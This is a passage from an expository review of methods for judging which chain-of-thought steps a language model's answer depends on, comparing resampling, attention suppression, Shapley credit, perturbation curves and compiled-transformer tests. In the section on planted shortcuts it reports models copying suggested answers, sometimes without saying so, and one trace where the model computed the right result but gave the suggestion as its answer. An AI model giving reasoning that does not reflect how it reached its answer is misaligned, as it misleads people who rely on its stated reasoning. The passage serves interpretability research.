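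*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) estimates how much of a prompt hint's effect passes through the chain of thought (the natural indirect effect) and how much does not (the natural direct effect). The indirect effect was larger than the direct effect more often when the outcome was a fall in the probability of the other options than when it was a rise in the probability of the hinted option. Whether a hint acts mainly through the chain of thought can therefore depend on which outcome the researcher measures, even when the intervention is the same.

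Macar and colleagues isolated an indirect route in their hint experiment, where the hint could act only through the pasted text. In their résumé experiment, they used a regression to estimate that, on average, 77.5% of the difference between Black female and White male candidates was mediated by the sentences the model wrote. But the regression involved no intervention, so sentences that accompany a decision without influencing it may have inflated the figure.

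### A plan that later text seldom reads

The plan in this example can have a large total effect and still get a low attention score. Suppose 60 sentences follow it. The nearest four write out the formula, and each gives the plan 10% of its attention. The other 56 use the formula, and each gives the plan 0.2%. A receiver-head score excludes the nearest four sentences, even though the plan affects the later ones through them, so the score is based on the 0.2%. Including them would raise the average to about 0.85%.

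Suppression would also give the plan a low score for its effect on the later text, because the model can still read the formula. Resampling would give it a high score because the model usually takes another approach without the plan. All three results would be correct. Sentence 13 of the base-16 trace may be a mild case of this, because the model follows its plan and writes out the expansion in the next few sentences.

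Two further interventions can check this explanation. Replacing only the plan while keeping the formula should change accuracy by about 2 points. Replacing the formula while keeping the plan should lower accuracy from 95% to about 50%. If replacing the plan has the larger effect, the plan must be influencing the answer by some other route.

The same idea can make suppression more precise, because ordinary suppression mixes the two routes. Blocking only the answer's attention to the plan, while keeping the internal vectors at the formula unchanged, measures the direct route within the model. Blocking only the formula's attention to the plan measures how much the plan affects the answer through those vectors.

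### A result that the model would write anyway

Now suppose a sentence states that a tank holds 240 litres, and later sentences repeatedly use that number. With the sentence in place, the model answers correctly in 90% of rollouts. When the researcher resamples the sentence, the model still states the 240 in 95% of rollouts, and these are also correct 90% of the time. The remaining 5% never state it and are correct only 40% of the time. Overall accuracy is

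$$0.95 \times 0.90 + 0.05 \times 0.40 = 0.875$$

The loss is 2.5 percentage points. With 100 rollouts on each side, its standard error is about 4.5 points, so it is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

On the original trace, however, later sentences may attend heavily to the 240, and suppression may have a large effect, at least on the first sentence that copies the number. These results are consistent with the resampling result. The sentence supplied the number in this trace, but if the model hadn't written it there, it would nearly always have produced it another way.

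Filtering out repeats helps only if the model restates the result immediately. If all 95 restatements come at the original position, the filter leaves only the five rollouts that never state the result. The counterfactual importance is then about 0.75 nats, though with five rollouts the accuracy has a standard error of 22 percentage points. If 60 restatements come at that position and 35 come a few sentences later, the filter leaves 40 rollouts, with an accuracy of about 84%. The counterfactual importance falls to 0.019 nats, about a fortieth of the earlier value. Macar and colleagues use their resilience procedure to check for these later restatements.

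A user who wants to know where the 240 in an answer came from needs to measure a sentence's effect within that one trace, which Wei and colleagues call local causality. Whether the model needs to write the sentence at all depends on its effect on the distribution of traces. These are different quantities, so sampling more rollouts won't remove the difference between them.

### Redundant causes

The tank example is a case of overdetermination, where a result would have happened without the step because other steps or the context also lead to it. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, gives the example of two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, when either rock alone would have broken it. The bottle still breaks if one rock is taken away, so removing one cause at a time makes it look as if neither rock mattered.

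When a trace states the 240 twice, deleting one statement may not change the answer because the other remains. The researcher can test for this by deleting both together. Resampling has a slightly different problem, which philosophers call preemption. Once the first statement is removed, the model may produce another that wasn't in the original trace, so the researcher has to search each new rollout for it.

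A null result therefore does not show that a step had no role. *Representation in large language models* (2025) makes this point about interventions on a model's internal activations. The Halpern–Pearl theory of causation, which *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) examines, allows tests that keep some variables at their original values while changing others. In a reasoning trace, this could mean disabling the other sources of the 240, then checking whether the remaining sentence matters.

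Zhao and colleagues similarly alter the numbers in all the earlier steps before testing a step. A step that matters only after this change is probably redundant in the original trace. But almost any relevant sentence might matter once enough of the others are gone, so a positive result is hard to interpret unless the researcher reports what they disabled.

Redundancy seems to be common in reasoning traces. Nikankin and colleagues cite it to explain the weak effects of their single-step edits, although editing steps that contribute nothing would also have little effect. Du and colleagues found that responses to easier mathematics problems were less likely to contain any step that clearly changed the chance of the final answer. Nearly every response to the hard AIME competition problems had at least one such step.

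Mueller cautions that, as of 2024, nobody had shown that large language models contain groups of components that are fully redundant at the same moment. The components' effects usually add up, so removing one still makes a measurable difference. Full redundancy is easier to imagine in text, where a later sentence can repeat a number exactly.

The most direct test is to remove every statement of the 240 and stop the model from writing it again. If the answer depends on the written number, accuracy should fall to about 40%. If accuracy stays near 90%, the model doesn't need to write the number down, however much attention the sentence stating it received.

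Another test changes only the value. The researcher replaces 240 with 250 wherever it appears and checks whether the model gives the answer that 250 implies. That answer would be more specific evidence that the model uses the value than a fall in accuracy, which could come from the edit disrupting the reasoning in some other way. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) reports such a test on multiplication. When the researchers changed a carried digit from 2 to 4, the model wrote 8493 × 7 = 59471 instead of 59451, which is the error that the new digit implies.

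### Sharing credit with Shapley values

Shapley values, from the theory of cooperative games, give a way to divide credit among redundant steps. Let $v(Z)$ be the model's accuracy when only the steps in the set $Z$ are present, and let $N$ be the set of all $n$ steps. The credit for step $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{Z \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|Z|!\,(n-|Z|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(Z \cup \{i\}) - v(Z)\big]$$

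The Shapley value of step $i$ is the average gain in accuracy from adding that step, taken over every order in which the steps could be added. Suppose a trace states the value 240 twice, and accuracy is 90% with either or both statements and 40% with neither. A statement adds 50 points if it comes first in the order and nothing if it comes second, so each gets a credit of 25 points. Deleting the statements one at a time would give each a score of zero.

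The credits always add up to the difference between having all the steps and having none, here 50 points. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) uses this property to prove that $m$ duplicates each get $1/m$ of their shared value. The proof covers whole rollouts that follow the same reasoning, but the argument for an equal split also applies to identical steps.

Equal credit doesn't reveal whether the steps are redundant. Suppose two different facts are both needed, so accuracy is 90% with both and 40% otherwise. Each fact gains 50 points only when it comes second, so each again gets 25. To distinguish these cases, the researcher can look at the pair:

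$$v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) + v(\varnothing)$$

This is −50 points for the duplicate statements and +50 for the two necessary facts.

Computation is another obstacle, because a trace of 144 sentences has $2^{144}$ subsets, or about $2 \times 10^{43}$. *SalaMAnder* (2025), which assigns credit to mathematical expressions in a chain of thought, reduces the computation by sampling subsets of each size.

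A more basic objection is that reasoning steps have a fixed order, but the Shapley formula gives weight to subsets that contain a conclusion and none of the steps that led to it. The model might never write such a text. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) applies Shapley values to sequences of actions and uses the observed sequence as evidence for its counterfactuals, but its formula still includes subsets with a late action and no earlier ones. One compromise is to average only over orders in which each step comes after the steps it depends on, though this requires knowing the dependencies in advance.

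If credit depended only on the order of the trace, the first statement of the 240 would get all 50 points and the second would get none. Advantage assigns credit this way because it records how the forecast changes as each step arrives. Equal shares are better for finding which sentences carry the information, while credit by order is better for finding when the forecast changed.

Shapley values also don't determine what to measure. If the researcher removes both statements but lets the model continue freely, the model may restate the number and reach 87.5%, leaving only 2.5 points to divide between the statements.

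### The final answer or the text in between

A step can affect later sentences without affecting the final answer, and this may be common towards the end of a trace. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) tracked the probability of the answer after each reasoning step. The model's guesses typically changed until it reached a "commitment boundary", often a single step, after which one answer stayed highly probable. Stopping there shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with little effect on performance.

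Bogdan and colleagues focused on sentences before the point where more than 98% of resamples gave the same answer. After that point, a sentence such as "Let me check the total" may still determine the next ten sentences. A method that measures effects on later text should give it a high score, and one that measures effects on the answer should give it almost zero. The two kinds of score should therefore disagree more in a study that includes these later sentences.

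Nikankin and colleagues also measured how far single-step edits moved the model's internal activations at later steps. Deleting a step or replacing it with filler generally moved these activations more than paraphrasing it, even though the edits rarely affected whether the model could reach the right answer. The differences did not reveal distinct types of step.

Even two methods that measure effects on the same later text can estimate different quantities. Wei and colleagues use the log probability of the words the model wrote, while attention suppression compares the whole distribution of possible words. Suppose the model gave "19" a probability of 0.6, "20" a probability of 0.3 and "18" a probability of 0.1, and wrote "19". If hiding a sentence swaps the probabilities of "20" and "18", the log probability of "19" stays the same, but the KL divergence is 0.22 nats because the probabilities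 of the alternatives changed.

### Errors that the model corrects

Replacing a correct step with a wrong one may have no effect because the model corrects the error. Jia and Mu (2026) measured how often this happens in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. They took traces in which Google's Gemma-2-9B had answered correctly, corrupted one step, cut the trace there and had the model continue. The table gives the percentage for each outcome.

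| Problem set | Ignored the error | Explicitly corrected it | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 94.5 | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | 41.5 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 37.4 | 21.7 | 40.9 |

The division between ignoring and correcting an error is unreliable. The share of recovered cases classed as ignoring the error ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on the instructions Jia and Mu gave to the language model judging the outcomes. The share of wrong answers did not depend on those instructions.

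Jia and Mu attribute the differences between problem sets mainly to difficulty. Changing numbers led to wrong answers in 64.5% of cases on a multistep arithmetic task from BIG-Bench Hard, about 16 times the rate on GSM8K. But on the same task, other edits, such as confidently asserting a wrong answer, did so in at most about 24% of cases. The kind of edit therefore seems to matter a good deal on at least some hard problems.

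A model that explicitly corrects an error has probably attended to it, so the step containing the error can receive high attention and have a large effect on the later text but almost no effect on the answer. Mueller gives an example with the same structure, in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. Ducking depends on the boulder, and survival depends on ducking, but the boulder did not make survival more likely.

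Multiplying link strengths along a path in a graph of sentences can give the wrong total effect, which has to be measured separately. Suppose an error raises the chance of a correction from 0% to 90%, and a correction raises accuracy from 10% to 90%. Multiplying 0.9 by 0.8 gives an apparent gain of 72 points from the error. But accuracy with the error is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10% = 82%. If accuracy without the error is 90%, the error lowers accuracy by 8 points.

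### Attention without use

A sentence may also get attention because of its position or format, as with secondary attention sinks. A researcher can test for position by moving the sentence, unchanged, to another place where the reasoning still makes sense. If the sentence still gets the attention, its content or wording is the cause. If the text now in its old place gets the attention instead, position is the better explanation. Removing a line break or a box around a number tests for format in the same way.

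Zhao and colleagues tested whether extra attention makes a model use a step. They took cases where the model gave the right answer despite an altered step, multiplied the attention to that step by 100 in one layer, and counted how often the answer became wrong. With a Qwen-based DeepSeek model on competition problems, the answer became wrong in 6.2% of cases at the best layer. Adding a random vector to the step's internal activations had a similar effect, making 4.0% of answers wrong.

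They then added a vector computed from the difference between steps with high and low True-Thinking Scores, which changed 55.0% of the answers. Steering with such a vector also increased attention to the step by an average of 193%. Attention may therefore accompany the use of a step without being enough to cause it. For a Llama-based model on the same problems, however, multiplying attention changed 24.8% of answers, while adding the vector changed only 17.6%. Both methods acted on one layer at a time, so these results don't show what a coordinated change across many layers would do.

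### Edits that disturb the model

An intervention can also change the outcome because it leaves the model with unusual text. One control is to replace the sentence with an on-policy paraphrase, a sentence with the same meaning that the model itself wrote at that point. Suppose deleting a sentence lowers the average log probability of a later one by 0.30. If replacing it with the paraphrase lowers that probability by 0.25, most of the effect comes from changing the exact wording or disturbing the text, rather than from losing the idea. If the paraphrase lowers it by only 0.02, the idea probably matters.

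Disturbance can also hide an effect if the model ignores text that doesn't fit. Jia and Mu checked for this by counting how many of the words their edits introduced reappeared in the continuation. More of these words reappeared when the model reached a wrong answer than when it ignored the error, so at least some of the wrong answers came from the model using the false content.

Mueller recommends testing in both directions, by removing a component where it is active and activating it where it isn't. For a reasoning step, this means deleting the sentence from traces that contain it and adding it to traces that don't. Adding a plan to traces that lack one could reveal an effect that deletion misses because the model writes the deleted plan again. The added sentence should be one the model could have written there, or the test will have the same weakness.

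### Matching a pattern of scores to a test

When attention and resampling disagree about a step, suppression can agree with either one, which gives four patterns. The table lists the main rival explanations for each pattern and the tests that separate them.

| Pattern | Rival explanations | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| High attention, large suppression effect, low counterfactual importance | The model would restate the content; the sentence affects later text but not the answer | Remove all restatements together. Accuracy falls only if the answer needs the content. |
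| High attention, small suppression effect, low counterfactual importance | Position or format attracts attention; another copy in the trace supplies the same content | Move the sentence and see whether attention goes with it. Change the value in every copy and see whether the answer follows. |
| Low attention, small suppression effect, high counterfactual importance | The sentence acts through the next few sentences; its exact wording matters, not its idea | Block the indirect route by keeping the next sentences fixed. Swap in an on-policy paraphrase, which should leave accuracy unchanged if the idea matters. |
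| Low attention, large suppression effect, high counterfactual importance | The attention score misses the relevant heads or tokens; hiding any sentence there would disturb the model | Patch only the value and see whether the answer follows. Hide an irrelevant sentence of similar length and position for comparison. |

More than one explanation can apply to the same sentence. For example, a repeated result may be in a prominent position, so moving it could reduce the attention it receives even though later text uses its content. The size of each change is more informative than whether a change occurred.

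### When one method is wrong

Two methods contradict each other, and at least one must be wrong, if they make the same change to a step, treat the rest of the trace the same way, and measure the same outcome, yet their results differ by more than sampling noise can explain. For example, two versions of counterfactual importance could conflict in this way if they use embedding models that select different replacement sentences.

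A method can also fail to measure what it is meant to measure. If attention stays at a position after the sentence there has moved, the attention score doesn't measure that sentence's content. If hiding an irrelevant sentence has as much effect as hiding the one under study, the suppression score mostly reflects the disturbance caused by hiding any sentence. If the filter in resampling classifies "convert it to decimal" and "find the base-10 value" as different ideas, the resulting score misestimates counterfactual importance.

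A researcher should conclude that the methods measure different things when each correctly predicts the result of its own intervention and a measured mechanism accounts for the gap. In the tank example, the restatement rate of 95% and the two accuracies of 90% and 40% predict an accuracy of 87.5% after resampling. If the measured accuracy is 88%, restatement is enough to explain the result. If it is 70%, restatement can't explain the result, and something else about the new rollouts must differ.

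Whether a score is misleading also depends on what someone claims from it. Later text can attend to a sentence even when the answer doesn't depend on it. If removing every statement of the 240 leaves accuracy at 90%, the attention weights are still correct, but anyone who used them to claim that the answer depends on those statements was wrong. The 0.20 correlation between suppression and resampling can't show whether the two methods estimate different quantities or one of them failed, because it may combine sentences of both kinds.

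## Tasks and models where the true dependencies are known

When two methods disagree, a researcher needs a reference independent of both to find out which is wrong. Bogdan and colleagues had none, so they checked attention suppression against resampling, which is less precise but rests on fewer assumptions. The strongest reference is an artificial case in which the researcher knows beforehand what the answer depends on. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) built such cases before reasoning models existed. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, they modified datasets so that they knew which inputs mattered, then tested attention and two other scoring methods and found several deficiencies.

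### Procedural tasks with exact answers

A program that generates arithmetic problems can also solve them, so it can compute what the answer should be after any edit. In an example from *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026), the prompt sets n to 10 and defines two chains of variables from it. The first is l = n + 19, j = l + 17 and x = j + 2, and the second is m = n + 12, k = m + 3 and h = k + 4. The task is to find x, which is 48 and depends on n, l and j but not on m, k or h. If l is changed from 29 to 30, the program recalculates j and x and gets x = 49, whereas changing m leaves x at 48.

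Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, built three families of such tasks: arithmetic problems like this one, circuits of logic gates, and small networks in which the model must say whether a path leads from one node to another. Each problem has three versions, which the model sees separately: the original, one with a changed value or connection, and a placebo with an edit that shouldn't affect the answer. The model complies if it gives the program's new answer to the changed version.

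In the arithmetic tasks, the edit replaces a line of the problem with a given value, such as "S3 = 12 (given)", and the model starts from scratch. Compliance therefore shows that the model can solve the changed problem, but not that it used a sentence it had written itself. To test step importance, a researcher would have to make the same change in the model's own trace and let the model continue from there. The program could still supply the correct answer.

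### The effect of keeping only correct traces

Some researchers analyse only traces that end in a correct answer. Pan and Pan measured how this selection affects compliance, using 1,000 arithmetic problems and Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3.

| | Complied with the edit | Did not comply |
|---|---|---|
| Original answer correct | 299 | 216 |
| Original answer wrong | 208 | 277 |

The model complied on 507 of the 1,000 problems, or 50.7%. Among the 515 whose original version it solved, it complied on 299, or 58.1%. Dropping the wrong answers raised the compliance rate by 7.4 percentage points, although the model was the same. If $A=1$ means that the model complied and $C=1$ means that its original answer was correct, the gap is

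$$P(A{=}1 \mid C{=}1) - P(A{=}1) = \frac{\text{Cov}(A,C)}{P(C{=}1)} = \frac{0.299 - 0.507 \times 0.515}{0.515} \approx 0.074$$

The gap is zero if compliance and correctness are unrelated, or if the model is always right. Here, the model tended to be both correct and compliant on easy problems. With one editable operation, it solved 75% of the originals and complied on 92% of the edited versions. With eight, it solved 36% and complied on 41%. The number of operations accounts for 43% of the gap, and the rest is unexplained. Three other models had gaps of 1.6 to 6.0 points, and only the largest was statistically significant on its own.

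Pan and Pan also reviewed how 18 papers selected their data. They note that Bogdan and colleagues balanced correct and incorrect traces in their mathematics experiments but used only correct ones in a multiple-choice test. Jia and Mu also started from correct answers when they planted errors in traces, so their results may not hold for traces in general.

When a program can supply the new answer to every problem, researchers don't need to drop any traces. But compliance is harder to interpret on problems the model originally got wrong, because the model may reach the new answer by coincidence.

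### Planted shortcuts

A correctness filter can also affect how many shortcuts a study finds. Pan and Pan added suggested answers to their problems, about 70% of them correct, and kept the same suggestions when they edited a value. A model that copies a correct suggestion therefore gets the original problem right but the edited one wrong.

With neutral wording, the detector found no copying, though it would miss cases where a model copied a correct suggestion without saying so. When the wording pressed GLM-5.3 to use the suggestion, it did so on 5 of 50 problems. All five suggestions were correct, so those traces would pass a correctness filter. In a separate test, the prompt told DeepSeek-V4-Pro to rely on a stated value. The model gave that value on all 12 problems where it was wrong, and the filter would remove those traces.

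In one such trace, the model worked out the correct result and then gave the suggested value as its final answer. In the task's graph, the answer depends on the steps that led to the correct result, but the model's answer came from the suggestion. A method that rated those steps as important for the answer would match the graph but be wrong about the model.

### Controlled redundancy

In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tried to control how many cues point to the answer. They wrote 100 examples for each of four tasks. They then removed one sentence of the model's reasoning at a time and asked the model to answer from the rest. The table shows step necessity, the percentage of sentences whose removal changed the answer.

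| Task | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Claude Opus | GPT-OSS-120B | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review with one telling word | 8 | 3 | 18 | 100 |
| Review with two or three conflicting cues | 28 | 35 | 30 | 99 |
| Classification from three independent features | 7 | 11 | 35 | 66 |
| Three or four chained calculations | 18 | 7 | 43 | 98 |

If extra cues acted as backups, necessity should fall as cues are added. From one telling word to three independent features, necessity fell sharply for MiniMax, barely changed for DeepSeek, and rose for Claude and GPT-OSS. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that conflicting cues produce the highest necessity in MiniMax, DeepSeek and Claude, but GPT-OSS showed higher necessity on both the features and the calculations than on conflicting cues.

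The tasks differ in more than the number of cues, so they can't isolate the effect of that number. The prompt also contains the full review or problem after a sentence is removed, so the model can find even a single cue there. Another possible cause of MiniMax's scores near 100% is that it failed to give a usable answer when sentences were missing. When asked for a direct answer on a standard set of film reviews, it was right at most 1% of the time, though guessing between "positive" and "negative" would give about 50%, so it may have failed to give usable answers there too. Repeating the test with no sentence removed would check this.

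A cleaner experiment would state a value one, two or three times in the trace, remove every other source of it, and then delete the copies one at a time. If the model uses the value, its answer should change only after the last copy is deleted.

Two redundant routes to an answer are enough to bring necessity down to zero, because removing a step from one leaves the other intact. Basu and Chakraborty argue that redundancy can't explain very low necessity. They measured 0.1% for GPT-5.4 on the standard film reviews and say this would take at least 1,000 independent routes. They rely on a reasonable bound, that necessity is at most $1/k$ when there are $k$ routes, each sufficient alone. But this bound only sets a maximum number of routes for a given necessity, so it doesn't support their claim of a minimum.

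### Compiled and specially trained models

In all these tasks, the researcher knows how the problem works but not how the model solves it. A compiled transformer removes this uncertainty, because someone writes a program and converts it directly into the model's weights. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that does this. *InterpBench* (2024) provided 86 partly synthetic models with known circuits and used them to rank circuit-finding methods. These models produce their output in a single pass, without writing any reasoning. *Weights to Code* (2026) does the reverse, extracting a readable program from a specially designed model after training.

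Newer compiled models run for many steps, though not all of them write a trace. *Loom* (Turkcan, 2026) describes one that runs C programs, one instruction per pass, and keeps its whole state in a fixed-size block of numbers. In March 2026, the AI company Percepta announced a different design that runs programs inside the model's ordinary generation loop and uses attention to look up stored values in its context. *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?* (@austegard.com) explains and checks this design.

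The construction most like a chain of thought exists only as a mathematical proof. In *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers*, Li, Svete and colleagues (2026) show how a transformer can run a program by writing every change to its memory into its trace, as an address followed by a value. To read a value, the transformer uses one attention step to find the latest entry for that address and a second to retrieve the value. The model writes its own trace and depends on it in an exactly known way, but the trace records only memory changes, not plans or doubts.

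Compiled models don't suit every importance method. Li and colleagues' model always chooses the most probable token, so it would rewrite any step identically, and resampling would give every step a score of zero. To use resampling, researchers would have to add random errors at a known rate. Chawla and Dhiman (2026), in *LM2*, compiled a small story generator into an open Qwen model for practical use. The generator stores its record of recent characters in recurrent layers, which carry information forward without attention weights, so reading attention would miss it.

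In the closest available test with a model that writes its own reasoning, the model is trained rather than compiled. In *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models*, Lumbantobing and Situngkir (2026) wrote a program for an Indonesian method of doing arithmetic from left to right, turned its steps into text, and trained an 86-million-parameter model on that text. The program's graph shows which earlier piece of text each later piece should depend on. They compared this graph with the model's attention weights. They also blocked attention from one piece of text to another to test whether this harmed predictions more when the graph linked the two.

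The model solved over 80% of new problems. It first learned to follow the procedure, but later in training it could also retrieve intermediate results without working through the steps, so the program's graph no longer fully described what the model did.

### A three-step arithmetic test

A small example shows what each method should report when the answer is known. The prompt defines p = 14 + 9, r = 8 + 5 and q = 6 × 7, and asks for p + q. The model writes:

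1. p = 23
2. r = 13
3. q = 42
4. So q is 42
5. p + q = 65

The answer uses p, doesn't use r, and uses q, which the trace states twice.

Suppose the model gets each of p, q and r right 80% of the time and one too high otherwise, but never makes a mistake in copying or in the final sum. Like Li and colleagues' construction, it takes each value from the latest line that states it. If that line is missing, it uses an earlier one, and it never recalculates a value from the prompt. The methods should then report the following effects on the final answer:

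| Method | p = 23 | r = 13 | q = 42, first time | q = 42, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling: change in the chance of answering 65 | 16 points | 0 | 20 points | 0 |
| Deletion: fall in the probability of 65 | Large | None | None | None |
| Attention from the last line | High | None | None | High |
| Suppression: change in the predicted answer | Large | None | None | None |
| Adding 10 to the value: new answer | 75 | 65 | 65 | 75 |

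If the model keeps line 1, it still has to calculate q, so it has an 80% chance of answering 65. If it rewrites line 1, the chance is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. By line 3, p is already correct, so the chance is 100% if the model keeps line 3 and 80% if it rewrites it. The two values matter equally to the sum, and their scores of 16 and 20 percentage points differ only because of their order.

Deletion and suppression fail to identify q as important because each leaves one copy of it in place. Line 4 takes its value from the first copy, so that copy should still have a large effect on line 4.

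Every entry in the table is correct for this model, yet the rank correlation between attention and resampling across the four lines is −0.24. The two methods' scores can therefore be weakly or even negatively correlated when both methods work perfectly.

The test can still expose errors. A method that finds a clear effect of r on the answer is wrong about this model. Counterfactual importance will fail on line 1 if its similarity filter treats "p = 24" as a restatement of "p = 23". Receiver-head scores leave out nearby sentences, so testing them requires a longer version of the trace with filler between the lines.

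### Checking that the model follows the graph

An ordinary model may not behave like this one. It could easily add 14 + 9 again from the prompt, or work out the whole sum without the trace. If suppressing line 1 then has no effect, the method may be correct, and the task's graph may not match the dependencies in the model's computation.

A few checks can narrow this down before anyone scores the steps:

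- *Ask for the answer without reasoning.* If the model is usually right, it doesn't need the trace, and the problem should be harder or use invented operations.
- *Change the values in the trace.* The answer should follow a change to p, or to both copies of q, and ignore a change to r. Intermediate lines should change too, as they did in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*.
- *Remove the other source.* Once the model has written p = 23, delete or block the definition of p in the prompt. If the answer then changes, the model was still using the prompt.
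- *Add a wrong suggested answer.* If the model gives it, the graph doesn't describe how the model reached that answer.

These checks are interventions, mostly on the text, so testing on models that pass them may favour methods that edit text. The checks would be less one-sided if they also changed the model's internal activations. It is also better to use separate problems to accept or reject a model and task as a whole, because keeping only the individual traces that pass would create a selection effect, much as keeping only correct answers does.

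### From toy tasks to long traces

A method's failure on a toy task is usually more informative than its success. *Tracr* recommends treating results on compiled models as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation", and *InterpBench* makes a similar argument. A method that can't find the step the model used among four lines is unlikely to find it among 144, unless it failed for a reason specific to the toy model, such as the lack of randomness in Li and colleagues' construction.

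Long traces add difficulties that a five-line problem doesn't have, such as the distance between steps. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) compared attention-suppression scores with annotated links between steps in traces from QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, on competition mathematics. The scores predicted the links better than chance, but not significantly better than choosing the nearest steps. A toy test could include this difficulty by placing the used step far from the answer and an unused one next to it.

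Unused steps may also have more influence on later text in a natural trace. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* measured how much a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model's predictions for each step depended on earlier steps. On a standard set of competition mathematics problems, about 36% of this dependence was on steps that a language model judged not to lead to the answer. But removing all such steps and regenerating the answer changed accuracy by at most half a percentage point for eight of ten combinations of model and dataset.

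Arithmetic tasks also mostly test calculations, not the plans and doubts that scored high in Bogdan and colleagues' experiments. Plans and doubts have no value to edit and no place in the program's graph. A task could include a plan by offering two procedures that give different results and having the model choose one in its trace. The program could then calculate the answer for either choice, so the sentence where the model chooses would have a known effect.

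## Checking importance scores when the true dependencies are unknown

Most traces come from problems with no underlying program to show which steps the answer depends on. Researchers therefore check importance scores against a substitute. They delete the top-ranked steps and measure how much performance drops, search for the fewest steps that still give the answer, train a classifier on the scores, use rollouts to estimate the model's chance of success, or ask a reader which steps matter. Each substitute implies its own definition of importance, and a method can do well simply because it shares that definition.

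### Perturbation curves

If a ranking is good, deleting its top steps should do more damage than deleting others. To test this, Wei and colleagues take one unit of the model's output and a ranking of the units before it. They delete the top-ranked unit, then the top two, and so on up to 20% of the earlier units. Each time, they measure how much less probable the original output unit has become. If $\ell_t$ is the mean log probability per token of unit $t$, the perturbation curve is

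$$D_t(k) = \ell_t(\text{nothing deleted}) - \ell_t(\text{top } k \text{ units deleted})$$

They average the curves over all the output units in a trace and measure the area underneath. A larger area means the ranking placed the influential units earlier. Suppose a sentence has ten units before it, so the test deletes at most two. With one ranking, the log probability falls by 0.5 after the first deletion and by 0.7 after both. With another, it falls by 0.1 after the first and by 0.7 after both. Both curves end at the same height, but the areas under them are 8.5 and 4.5, with the horizontal axis in per cent.

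The table shows the areas for four models on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The areas are only comparable within a column.

| Source of the ranking | DeepSeek, Llama-based, 8B | DeepSeek, Qwen-based, 14B | DeepSeek, Qwen3-based, 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttriCoT | 231 | 217 | 139 | 167 |
| KL divergence, without the logarithm | 196 | 182 | 123 | 161 |
| Best ranking by a prompted language model | 136 | 154 | 62 | 72 |
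| Best single-layer attention shortcut | 107 | 111 | 66 | 58 |

The second row adapts attention suppression by deleting each unit from the text instead of changing attention. The first two rows therefore use the same deletions and differ in how they measure the effect, so the difference between 231 and 196 doesn't show that black-box deletion works better than white-box attention suppression. Only the last row uses the model's internals. Wei and colleagues did not grade receiver-head scores or full attention suppression.

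AttriCoT also came first on competition mathematics and on two sets of multiple-choice questions, one of them on PhD-level science. Its areas there were 9% to 21% larger than those of the KL score. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, its lead was only 0.3% to 4% for three models. The two methods tied for Qwen3-8B, with 292.4 for the KL score and 291.7 for AttriCoT and standard errors of about 3. Qwen3-8B's steps also kept their influence over longer distances on these puzzles than the other models' steps did, but nobody has shown that this explains the tie.

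### Grading deletion by deletion

AttriCoT's default score for a unit is the fall in log probability when that unit is deleted. The first point on the perturbation curve is this same fall for the top-ranked unit, so no other ranking can beat AttriCoT at that point, whatever the model is doing.

The later points are a fairer test, because the combined effect of several deletions can differ from the sum of their separate effects. Suppose a number appears twice in a trace. Deleting either copy alone changes nothing, but deleting both lowers the log probability of a later sentence by 1.0. Deleting either of two other sentences lowers it by 0.1. AttriCoT ranks those two sentences first, so its first two deletions lower the log probability by 0.2, whereas deleting the two copies first would lower it by 1.0. AttriCoT's lead over most of the curves suggests that such cases are too rare in these traces,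 or their effects too small, to cancel its early advantage.

That is useful, but it doesn't show that deletion finds the steps the model relied on. If deleting a step makes later text improbable because it leaves a gap in the argument, the step will look important on both the score and the test. Drawing the curve by blocking attention instead would bias the test towards attention suppression in the same way.

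The result for the single-layer shortcut is easier to interpret. The shortcut is meant to predict the effect of a real deletion from one pass through the model, so its low areas show that it predicts deletions poorly, even though Wei and colleagues reported the best layer they found for each model. On the Llama-based model, it did about as well as asking the model to rank the units after showing it one example from AttriCoT's results.

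The comparison has no random ranking, so we can't tell how much of an area of 107 would come from deleting a random fifth of the earlier text. The curves also take far more computation than the scores. For a trace with 10 prompt units and 100 output units, AttriCoT needs about 110 passes through the model, while grading one ranking with the curves needs about 1,190. To limit the computation, Wei and colleagues merged neighbouring steps until no trace had more than 100, so a "step" in a long trace can be several paragraphs.

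### The shortest sufficient subset

Nikankin and colleagues grade a ranking by how much of the trace it allows them to throw away. Their procedure is as follows:

1. They keep only problems that the model solves with its reasoning and fails at least four times out of five without it.
2. They remove sentences that state the answer, then cut the trace at the first point where the text so far is enough to reach it. This leaves between 34% and 64% of the steps, depending on the model and problem set.
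3. They discard, all at once, the steps that a scoring method identifies as having no influence on the answer.
4. They try removing the remaining steps one at a time, starting with the lowest-ranked, and undo any removal that makes the rest fail one of two tests.

One test is sufficiency. The model must give the right answer in at least four of five attempts when it has to answer immediately after the shortened trace. The other is attainability, which checks that the shortened trace is still something the model might have written. It uses perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log probability per token, which is higher for more surprising text. Let $p_{\text{full}}$, $p_{\text{short}}$ and $p_{\text{bare}}$ be the perplexities of the full trace, the shortened trace and the bare answer, each placed straight after the prompt. Then

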